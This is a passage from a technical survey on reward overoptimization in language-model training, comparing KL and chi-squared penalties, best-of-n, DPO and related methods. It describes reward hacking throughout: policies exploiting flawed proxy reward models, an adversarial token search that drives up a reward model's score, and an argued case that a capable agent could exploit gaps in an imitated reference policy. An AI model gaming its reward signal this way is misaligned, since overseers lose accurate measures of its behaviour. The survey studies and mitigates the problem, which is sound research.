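A KL divergence that is harmless with one optimization method may greatly reduce true reward with another. Gao and colleagues found that as KL divergence increased, true reward rose and later fell far more slowly with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with log n, whereas reinforcement learning builds each update on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The gain in proxy reward may therefore be a better scale than KL divergence for comparing methods.

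Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the general pattern with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They took best-of-n to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence, and reported KL values as high as 150 for PPO. These figures are not on the same scale, because for PPO they averaged half the squared log-ratio between the trained and starting policies, which approximates KL divergence only when the policies are close. If they averaged over whole responses, a value of 150 corresponds to a true KL divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats. Comparing published KL figures therefore requires checking how each team calculated them.

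The results on policy size are more encouraging for using distance as a gauge. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with higher true reward and gained less from optimization, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. One explanation they suggest is that a larger policy models the human demonstrations better, and so is a better prior in Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian sense.

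Two policy sizes are weak evidence, and a later result does not fit. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training with a reward for varied output in place of a KL penalty. Models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters moved away from the reference steadily without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family overoptimized severely at similar KL divergences. The middle-sized model did worst, so size alone cannot explain the difference, and a distance that is safe for one model may not be safe for another in the same family.

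In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. True reward depended only on the KL divergence a policy had reached, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. The penalty did raise *proxy* reward at a given divergence, presumably by discouraging changes that increased the divergence without improving the proxy score. True reward did not measurably improve, so the additional proxy reward was essentially all error.

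This fits poorly with the idea that the penalty steers training toward well-scored responses, but the penalty can still be useful, because early stopping helps when nobody can see where true reward peaks. The researchers also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Lambert instead holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Coste and colleagues found that a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that this significantly lowered the true reward achieved. That would make sense if the penalty works like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may also stop the policy before true reward peaks.

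True reward may fall from the start, or never fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator that adds the same constant to every true reward leaves the ranking intact, so best-of-n with that evaluator never lowers true reward. The paper also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on when true reward rises throughout, declines immediately, or declines and then recovers.

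*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports results for a legal reasoning model whose actual accuracy was measured directly, without a gold model. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 percent. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Training software often reports KL per token, and if this run did so, the KL for a 300-token answer was about 2 nats. A developer relying on a limit of, say, 10 nats would have had no warning that accuracy was falling. On a larger set of 320 examples, the trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points below the original's.

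### Decline without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same rise and fall in true reward with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. DPO always favors a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses, IPO aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough.

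The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. The policies' win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Policies with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. This decline began during the first pass through the data, so repeated examples cannot explain it. Penalizing length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

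The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted them about as well as the formula did. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The results are good evidence of a peak but weak evidence about the exact shape of the curve around it.

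Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference at the same penalty strength and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. The two findings are compatible because the policy also acts as the reward model in these methods, so a larger model improves both, whereas Gao and colleagues varied the policy's size and kept the reward model fixed.

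Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that these methods restrain the policy only on the stored responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with anything. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and is lowest when those two probabilities are equal. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1, 1 and 98 percent.

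The researchers tested this in a toy problem, a small tree of choices with a single comparison between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside that comparison. In the language model experiments, how accurately DPO and SLiC policies ranked the stored pairs had little or no relation to their win rates. Training without a separate reward model can therefore still move a policy outside the region where its training signal was validated.

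### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the greatest gain that optimization can achieve. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, this gain grows in proportion to

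√min(log M, K).

They derive the law from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so it averages μ. The optimized policy may use M comparisons, on pairs that somebody chose without knowing the rewards. Let G be its average true reward minus μ. Then

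G ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof establishes two separate limits. The limit from K uses a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity f whose averages exist:

E_new[f] ≤ KL(new ‖ start) + log E_start[e^f].

Set f = t · (reward − μ) for some positive number t. Because the rewards are normally distributed and the starting policy ignores them, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes tG ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

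G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because the comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so their expected reward is still μ. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses in the data. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2·log m) above the mean. Because the number of relevant responses is random, the bound uses 1 + 2pM in place of m.

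The researchers also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses ranks them completely. The policy then draws up to e^K of the relevant ones and picks the best, which uses at most K nats. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, because a response's share of wins over many comparisons still indicates its approximate rank.

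We can check the first limit against best-of-n. With a perfect evaluator and normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 standard deviations on average. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 5.91 nats, and the limit at that divergence is 3.44 standard deviations.

The law limits how high true reward can peak, but it doesn't determine how far true reward falls afterward. In the construction that reaches the ceiling, the evaluator gives every uncompared response the average score, which is the best available guess. Beyond a certain point, optimizing harder against this evaluator neither raises nor lowers true reward. Overoptimization occurs only when an evaluator scores some unfamiliar responses too high.

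To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each one they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They also tried reweighting the same responses by the exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the fits explained the following shares of the variation in peak reward:

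| Assumed growth with M | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. A statistical test could not separate the two for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted better for the two larger proxies. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, √log M explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent of the variation.

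Under this law, additional comparisons bring little. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the attainable gain by

√(log 300,000 / log 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) ≈ 1.26,

so 100 times as much data gives about a quarter more improvement. Doubling the data again would add less than 3 percent. By contrast, doubling K adds 41 percent for as long as the data can support it.

The figure of one quarter is rough. The full bound has p inside the logarithm. With p = 0.01, the same increase in data would raise the ceiling by 45 percent. The fitted curves also include an added constant, which changes the percentages. A gain proportional to log M would rise by 58 percent.

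Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, and the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. The fit therefore describes the effect of adding prompts, and adding comparisons on the same prompts might follow a different rule. All the test prompts were new, so every gain depended on the proxy generalizing to them from the training prompts. The theory represents this generalization only through p, so the close fit supports the formula better than it supports the explanation behind it. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the true rewards were not normally distributed, which suggests that the formula does not depend heavily on the assumption that they are.

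Both methods in the experiment chose among 8,192 sampled responses, so neither could move more than about 9 nats from the starting policy. The researchers have not yet tested the law with a trained policy or with human preferences.

### A gold model in place of people

Most of these measurements use a model to judge what counts as good. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defends this practice by comparing a small proxy that imitates a large gold model to a large reward model that imitates people, whose preferences are more complicated still. The analogy is reasonable for errors that come from a proxy being too small, but it does not cover errors that both models share. If the proxy and the gold model both score confident answers too highly, measured true reward keeps rising while people would already see a decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge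 that correlation between reward models could prevent their results from transferring. They add that people's labels may not match what people actually want, which their setup cannot capture.

A gold model also has a validated region, and strong optimization can take the policy outside it. One of the 2022 prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes letting water damage passing vehicles, which got 0.55. The experiment defines true reward as the gold score, so true reward rose, though most people would probably prefer the first answer.

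Experiments with people confirm the decline. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, quality as judged by human labelers rose and then fell under PPO. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports the same pattern for general instructions, with people supplying both the training comparisons and the final judgments. *AlpacaFarm* also tested two kinds of simulated annotator in place of people. A pool of 13 differently prompted language models, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, reproduced the rise and fall. A single GPT-4 annotator did not, even though it agreed with the human majority more often than the pool did. With GPT-4 as the annotator, best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, but people preferred PPO.

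The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels cause the decline by making the reward model worse. A single human label differed from the majority vote about 35 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4. Label noise cannot be the only cause, because true reward also fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels had no noise. But noise probably makes the decline begin earlier, so a KL limit chosen in a simulation with clean labels may be too high for a reward model trained on human labels.

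## Which divergence limits the damage: KL, chi-squared and others

A limit on KL divergence protects against a faulty evaluator only if extremely high scores are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that otherwise a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the reference policy while its average proxy reward grows without limit and its true reward does not improve.

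### Large rewards at almost no KL divergence

Suppose that, under the reference policy, a score exceeds t with probability t^−2, for any t of at least 1. The average score is 2. A score above 1,000 occurs once in a million responses, and such scores average 2,000. Now let a policy raise their probability to one in a thousand, leaving everything else in proportion. The average score rises by about 0.001 × 2,000 = 2, so it doubles. The KL divergence is

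0.001 · log(1,000) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

At β = 0.1, the policy pays a penalty of 0.0006 points for a gain of 2.

The objective has no maximum, because rarer and larger scores add even more points per nat of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above one million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds about 2 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.000013 nats. Raising the probability of a score above 10 billion to one in 100 million adds about 200 points, with a KL divergence of less than a millionth of a nat.

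If these enormous scores are mistakes, true reward barely changes, because the policy almost always behaves like the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It requires a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning its probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). With a lighter tail, the same change in the policy raises the average score very little. If a score exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the one-in-a-million threshold is 13.8, and making such scores a thousand times as common adds only 0.014 points to the average, at the same KL divergence of 0.0059 nats.

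They also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit. Both results have close equivalents when developers keep only responses that score above a rising threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it may not be enough to assume instead that errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues that meets these weaker conditions, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator makes no errors on responses whose true reward is more than one point from the average. Within one point, its errors are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from overrated middling responses, so even strict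 selection cannot raise average true reward above 1.

### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous.

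Random samples reveal little about extreme scores, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original and gain less than 0.03 points. A policy could gain far more at the same KL divergence by selecting among ordinary responses.

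These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not currently a danger for such reward models, but they don't rule it out. The tests measured the tails of the scores because nobody could observe the errors directly, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The results also don't explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true reward, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

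Optimization may also find heavier tails than sampling does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an attack that searched, under a KL penalty, for tokens to exploit a public reward model. The scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the targeted reward kept rising while a separate gold reward rose and then fell. A tail heavier than normal can still be light by the exponential definition, so this is evidence that the KL penalty failed to contain a fault, but weaker evidence that the fault was unlimited.

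Catastrophic Goodhart is also harder to reach in practice because training has to find the enormous scores before it can reinforce them. A run that samples 100,000 responses from the reference policy has about a 10 percent chance of finding a one-in-a-million response, and a score of 1,000 among scores that average 2 should be easy to notice in the logs. This is less reassuring for a future model that could work out where the evaluator fails without trying it.

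Developers can prevent the unlimited case by bounding the reward, but a bounded reward can differ from the real goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would leave the agent indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

KL divergence can also fail because of a flaw in the reference policy. Developers often trust the reference because it imitates people, but it only predicts what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent could exploit the difference between those predictions and what people would actually do.

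Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a 1 percent probability because its data cannot rule the action out. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is −log(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

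The gap is widest in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every pattern of behavior that fits its data, including one in which people act normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximizes the reward. The imitator gives more weight to patterns that shorter programs can describe. If describing this one takes 20 extra bits, its weight is at least about 2^−20, and a policy that follows it has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 · log(2) = 13.9 nats over its whole future after the event. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats for a single response.

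More training data helps very little. It makes simple events less likely to be unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, the researchers tested Mixtral, an open model, and found that it too tended not to rule out simple behaviors. An agent trained with a KL penalty toward Mixtral exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment does not test their assumption that the highest-reward policies are simple. They propose replacing the imitator with one that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists yet.

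A stricter divergence from the same imitator would help only partly. It would be harder to turn an action the imitator takes 1 percent of the time into a common one, but copying the imitator would still incur no penalty.

### How chi-squared divergence weighs a large ratio

Let w be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. KL divergence averages log w over the new policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence averages w itself and subtracts 1. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3 to the KL average and 10 to the chi-squared average. One that has become a thousand times as likely contributes 6.9 and 1,000.

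In the heavy-tailed example, this means that going further into the tail no longer gives the same gain with less divergence. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a chi-squared divergence of about 0.001²/0.000001 = 1. The equivalent increase for a score above one million also adds 2 points and has a divergence of 1.

Chi-squared divergence controls the average score only if the score has finite variance. The example is a borderline case with infinite variance, so a policy that spreads its probability increases over many score levels can achieve the same gain with a divergence below 1, though the divergence falls only slowly as levels are added. If the tail probability is t^−1.5, chi-squared divergence fails as KL divergence does, because the divergence needed for a fixed gain shrinks toward zero.

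The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. Under a KL penalty, w grows exponentially with the score. Under a penalty of (β/2)·χ², the best policy has

w = 1 + (score − average score)/β,

where the average is over the reference policy's responses. This holds as long as no ratio comes out negative. Below that point, the optimal policy drops the lowest-scoring responses entirely and rescales the rest.

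The made-up citations, which are one response in a thousand and score one point too high, show the difference:

| β | Share with KL penalty | Share with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 10% |

This comparison favors chi-squared divergence, because it is a heavier penalty at the same β. A fairer test uses the best β for each penalty. Suppose that 10 percent of the reference's responses are good answers, with a score and a true value of 1. Another 0.1 percent contain made-up citations, with a score of 3 and a true value of 0. All other responses have a score and a true value of 0. Under a KL penalty, the share of good answers peaks at 36 percent, at β = 0.49, when 21 percent of responses already contain made-up citations. Under a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.103, 97 percent of responses are good answers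 and 3 percent contain made-up citations. The linear formula lets a developer favor good answers strongly before overrated ones become common. But if β is lowered to 0.002, every response contains made-up citations.

### The theorem for correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues base their case for chi-squared divergence on a definition of a reasonable proxy. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Elsewhere it may be wrong by any amount. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's. Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

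Their earlier condition for true reward to improve comes from a fuller inequality. Let G_proxy and G_true be the gains over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations under that policy. Then

G_true ≥ (1/r) · [ G_proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

The proof uses only the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as the earlier error bound. Let a and b be the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Under that policy, a − r·b has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². This average equals G_proxy − r·G_true, so rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

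The guarantee is small for weak proxies. The gain in proxy reward cannot exceed √χ², so the guaranteed gain in true reward is at most √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, this limit is 0.63 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.9, but only 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

### Distance between actions and distance between situations

For an agent that acts many times, the divergence in the theorem compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

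A simplified version of the diabetes simulator shows how much this can differ from the distance between actions. A controller gives either a normal or a slightly reduced dose of insulin at each step. The base policy reduces the dose half the time, and the new policy does so 60 percent of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats

at every step. After 400 steps, the base policy has made about 200 reductions and the new one about 240. The base policy reaches 240 only about 4 times in 100,000. If the patient's body does not make up for the missing insulin, the new policy has brought about a condition that the base policy almost never produces, while the average distance between their actions stayed at 0.02 nats.

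Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a realistic simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. Its estimated odds approximate the ratio w, and the training algorithm turns them into a penalty. This method is called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

They compared the penalties in RLHF, in the traffic and diabetes simulators, and in two further settings. One is a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. The other is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

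| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Situations, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Situations, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Situations and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
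| Situations and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| *Base policy, no training* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Having a penalty at all makes by far the largest difference. Whether the penalty applies to actions or to situations matters second most. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalties on situations improved on the base policy, while penalties on actions brought essentially no improvement. There are no separate figures for situations in RLHF, because the two kinds of penalty are the same there.

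The evidence for chi-squared over KL divergence is weaker. Chi-squared did much better in the tomato grid, but the other differences are small, and KL divergence did better in two of the comparisons that used situations alone. In RLHF the gap was 0.13 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs.

The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by looking at true reward, which developers cannot do in practice. The table therefore shows what each penalty can achieve when true reward is known. Chi-squared penalties, and penalties on occupancy, did well over a wider range of strengths. That finding is more useful to developers, because a poor guess at the strength would do less harm. The researchers did not train an RLHF policy directly on the larger reward model that stood in for true reward, because they found that enough optimization could exploit that model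 as well.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the same definition but trains the policy against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. With rewards rescaled as before, this means maximizing

r · G_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G_proxy²).

The subtraction inside the square root removes the part of the policy's movement away from the base policy that raises the proxy. The known correlation fixes how much that part raises true reward, so only the rest of the movement can lower true reward.

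Setting this expression to zero gives G_proxy = √((1 − r²)·χ²), the same threshold as in the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues. Both results therefore guarantee a true improvement when the proxy gain exceeds this threshold, but the newer result guarantees a larger one. With a correlation of 0.9, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the older bound guarantees a true gain of 0.40 standard deviations and the newer one 0.46.

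In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and similar true reward. Part of the benefit came from training the discriminator for longer. ORPO's policies still visited some situations that the base policy never reached, where a correlation does not constrain the reward. Longer training made these visits less common. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar situations for any policy, which may mean that it missed them.

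The method does not use true reward to choose its settings, but it does not measure r either. The researchers tried several values of r and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return, choosing 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. Because r also determines which rewards count as possible, this choice partly sets the standard by which the method is judged. If r is too small, the policy is needlessly cautious. A variant reduces this caution by assuming that true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but its advantage shrank when true reward depended on unseen features.

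### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring chi-squared divergence to training on stored comparisons. Their method, χPO, changes the score that DPO gives a response from β · log w to

β · (w + log w).

The new term w comes from a chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty. The method keeps the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to zero, and that response's score can then no longer be recovered from the policy. The method also clips large differences between scores.

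Large probability ratios raise a response's score much more in χPO than in DPO. Making a response a thousand times as likely as it is under the reference model raises its score by 6.9β in DPO and by about 1,006β in χPO, so the χPO policy can match people's choices with much smaller changes in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest ratio at the χPO optimum is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant, compared with as much as e^(R/β) for a KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those figures are 11 and 22,000.

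A chi-squared penalty limits the damage because it grows faster than the evaluator's possible error as the policy moves away from the reference. By the earlier error bound, an evaluator with a root-mean-square error of s on the reference's responses can be wrong by up to s·z on the new policy's, where z = √(1 + χ²). The penalty subtracts β·z², apart from a constant. The difference s·z − β·z² is never more than s²/(4β), however far the policy moves. With s = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this ceiling is 0.0625. A KL penalty gives no such ceiling, because the possible error can grow exponentially with KL divergence while the penalty grows only in proportion to it.

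Huang and colleagues use this to bound how far χPO can fall short of any other policy. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

√C · s + β·C + s²/β,

where C measures how poorly the reference covers that other policy, as in the best-of-n bounds. The guarantee does not require the data to cover every policy that training might produce, as guarantees for DPO generally do. It does assume the Bradley–Terry model, and the error s can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The researchers also prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee for preferences in general, which may run in circles.

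They tested χPO on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

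At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO did about equally well, but a bad choice of settings does much less harm with χPO. Some of this advantage again comes from χPO's heavier penalty at the same β, since it stayed closer to the reference throughout. The experiment does not show that χPO would beat a DPO run with a carefully chosen β and early stopping.

### What other divergences forbid

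KL and chi-squared divergence are both *f-divergences*, which average f(w) over the reference policy's responses for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. KL divergence has f(w) = w · log w, and chi-squared has f(w) = (w − 1)². *Forward KL*, the divergence of the reference from the new policy, has f(w) = −log w. *Total variation* has f(w) = |w − 1|/2 and measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* averages each policy's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two.

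The table shows the value of each divergence for three changes. The first two move 1 percent of the policy's probability to a kind of response that was originally very rare. The third drops half of the reference's answers and doubles the probability of the rest. The rows use different scales, so values are best compared within a row.

| Divergence | 1% to a one-in-a-million response | 1% to a one-in-a-billion response | Dropping half the answers |
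|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.22 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Only KL and chi-squared divergence are noticeably higher for the rarer response, and the increase in KL is small. The other three are nearly the same for a response the reference gives once in a million times and one it never gives. Cohen and colleagues point out that a limit on total variation would give bad results even if the reference imitated people perfectly. A policy within a total variation of 0.01 from the reference can do anything at all 1 percent of the time.

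Forward KL instead prevents the model from dropping any answer that the reference gives, which preserves variety but puts no firm limit on new behavior. With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1, made-up citations would rise to 90 percent of responses, and all the original answers would share the remaining 10 percent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes the choice of f-divergence as a trade-off between concentrating on a few high-reward kinds of answer and covering all the kinds the reference gives. When the evaluator is unreliable, it matters more how fast the penalty grows as a response becomes many times likelier than under the reference, and a divergence that preserves variety can let it grow too slowly.

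Some measures are stricter than chi-squared divergence. *Rényi divergence* of order α is the logarithm of the average of w^α over the reference's responses, divided by α − 1. Order 2 gives log(1 + χ²). As the order increases, the largest ratios matter more, until only the largest one counts, which is the ratio that best-of-n and quantilizers cap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports experiments with orders from 2 to 10 on heavy-tailed rewards. With these orders, gold reward typically rose and leveled off, whereas with KL divergence it rose and then collapsed.

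### The price of a stricter divergence

A divergence that strongly penalizes making rare responses more common does so whether they are good or bad. In the fairer comparison above, made-up citations scored 3 but had a true reward of 0, and the chi-squared penalty held them to 3 percent of responses. If the rare responses were instead excellent answers with a true reward of 3, the chi-squared policy would still give them only 3 percent of the time, for an average true reward of about 1.06. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 would give them 86 percent of the time, for an average of 2.7. Because the scores are identical in the two cases, any given f-divergence penalty produces the same policy in both.

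This drawback is greatest when training is supposed to teach something new. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it by the same methods has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999. The bound for χPO reflects this drawback in the term β·C. With β = 0.01, the trained policy could score up to 10 points below that policy, apart from constants, so the bound guarantees nothing when scores range from 0 to 1.

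Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their method will sometimes unavoidably miss a better policy. For any correlation below 1 between proxy and true reward, they construct a case in which some policy improves both while doing only things the base policy sometimes does, yet their bound cannot certify an improvement by any policy. If the only way to improve is to do something the base policy never does, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply. In these cases, a strict penalty keeps true reward from falling below the base policy's but also prevents the better policy from being found.

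## Limits on each update versus total drift from the initial policy

The penalties discussed so far measure distance from a reference policy that normally stays fixed during training. The training algorithm often imposes a second limit, called a *trust region*, on how far a single update may move the policy from its previous version. Many small updates can still add up to a large *cumulative drift*, the total distance between the current policy and the initial one.

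### Why a single update needs a limit

Training proceeds in rounds. From the scores of each new batch of responses, the algorithm estimates an *advantage* for each token, which is how much better things turned out after that token than they usually do from the same point. To predict how a changed policy would score without generating new text, the algorithm reweights the old batch:

L(new) = average over old responses of the sum, over tokens, of [new(token)/old(token)] · advantage.

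This prediction is accurate for tiny changes and gets worse for larger ones. It adjusts for how likely the new policy is to choose each token, but assumes that the text leading up to that token is as common as before. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on the resulting error:

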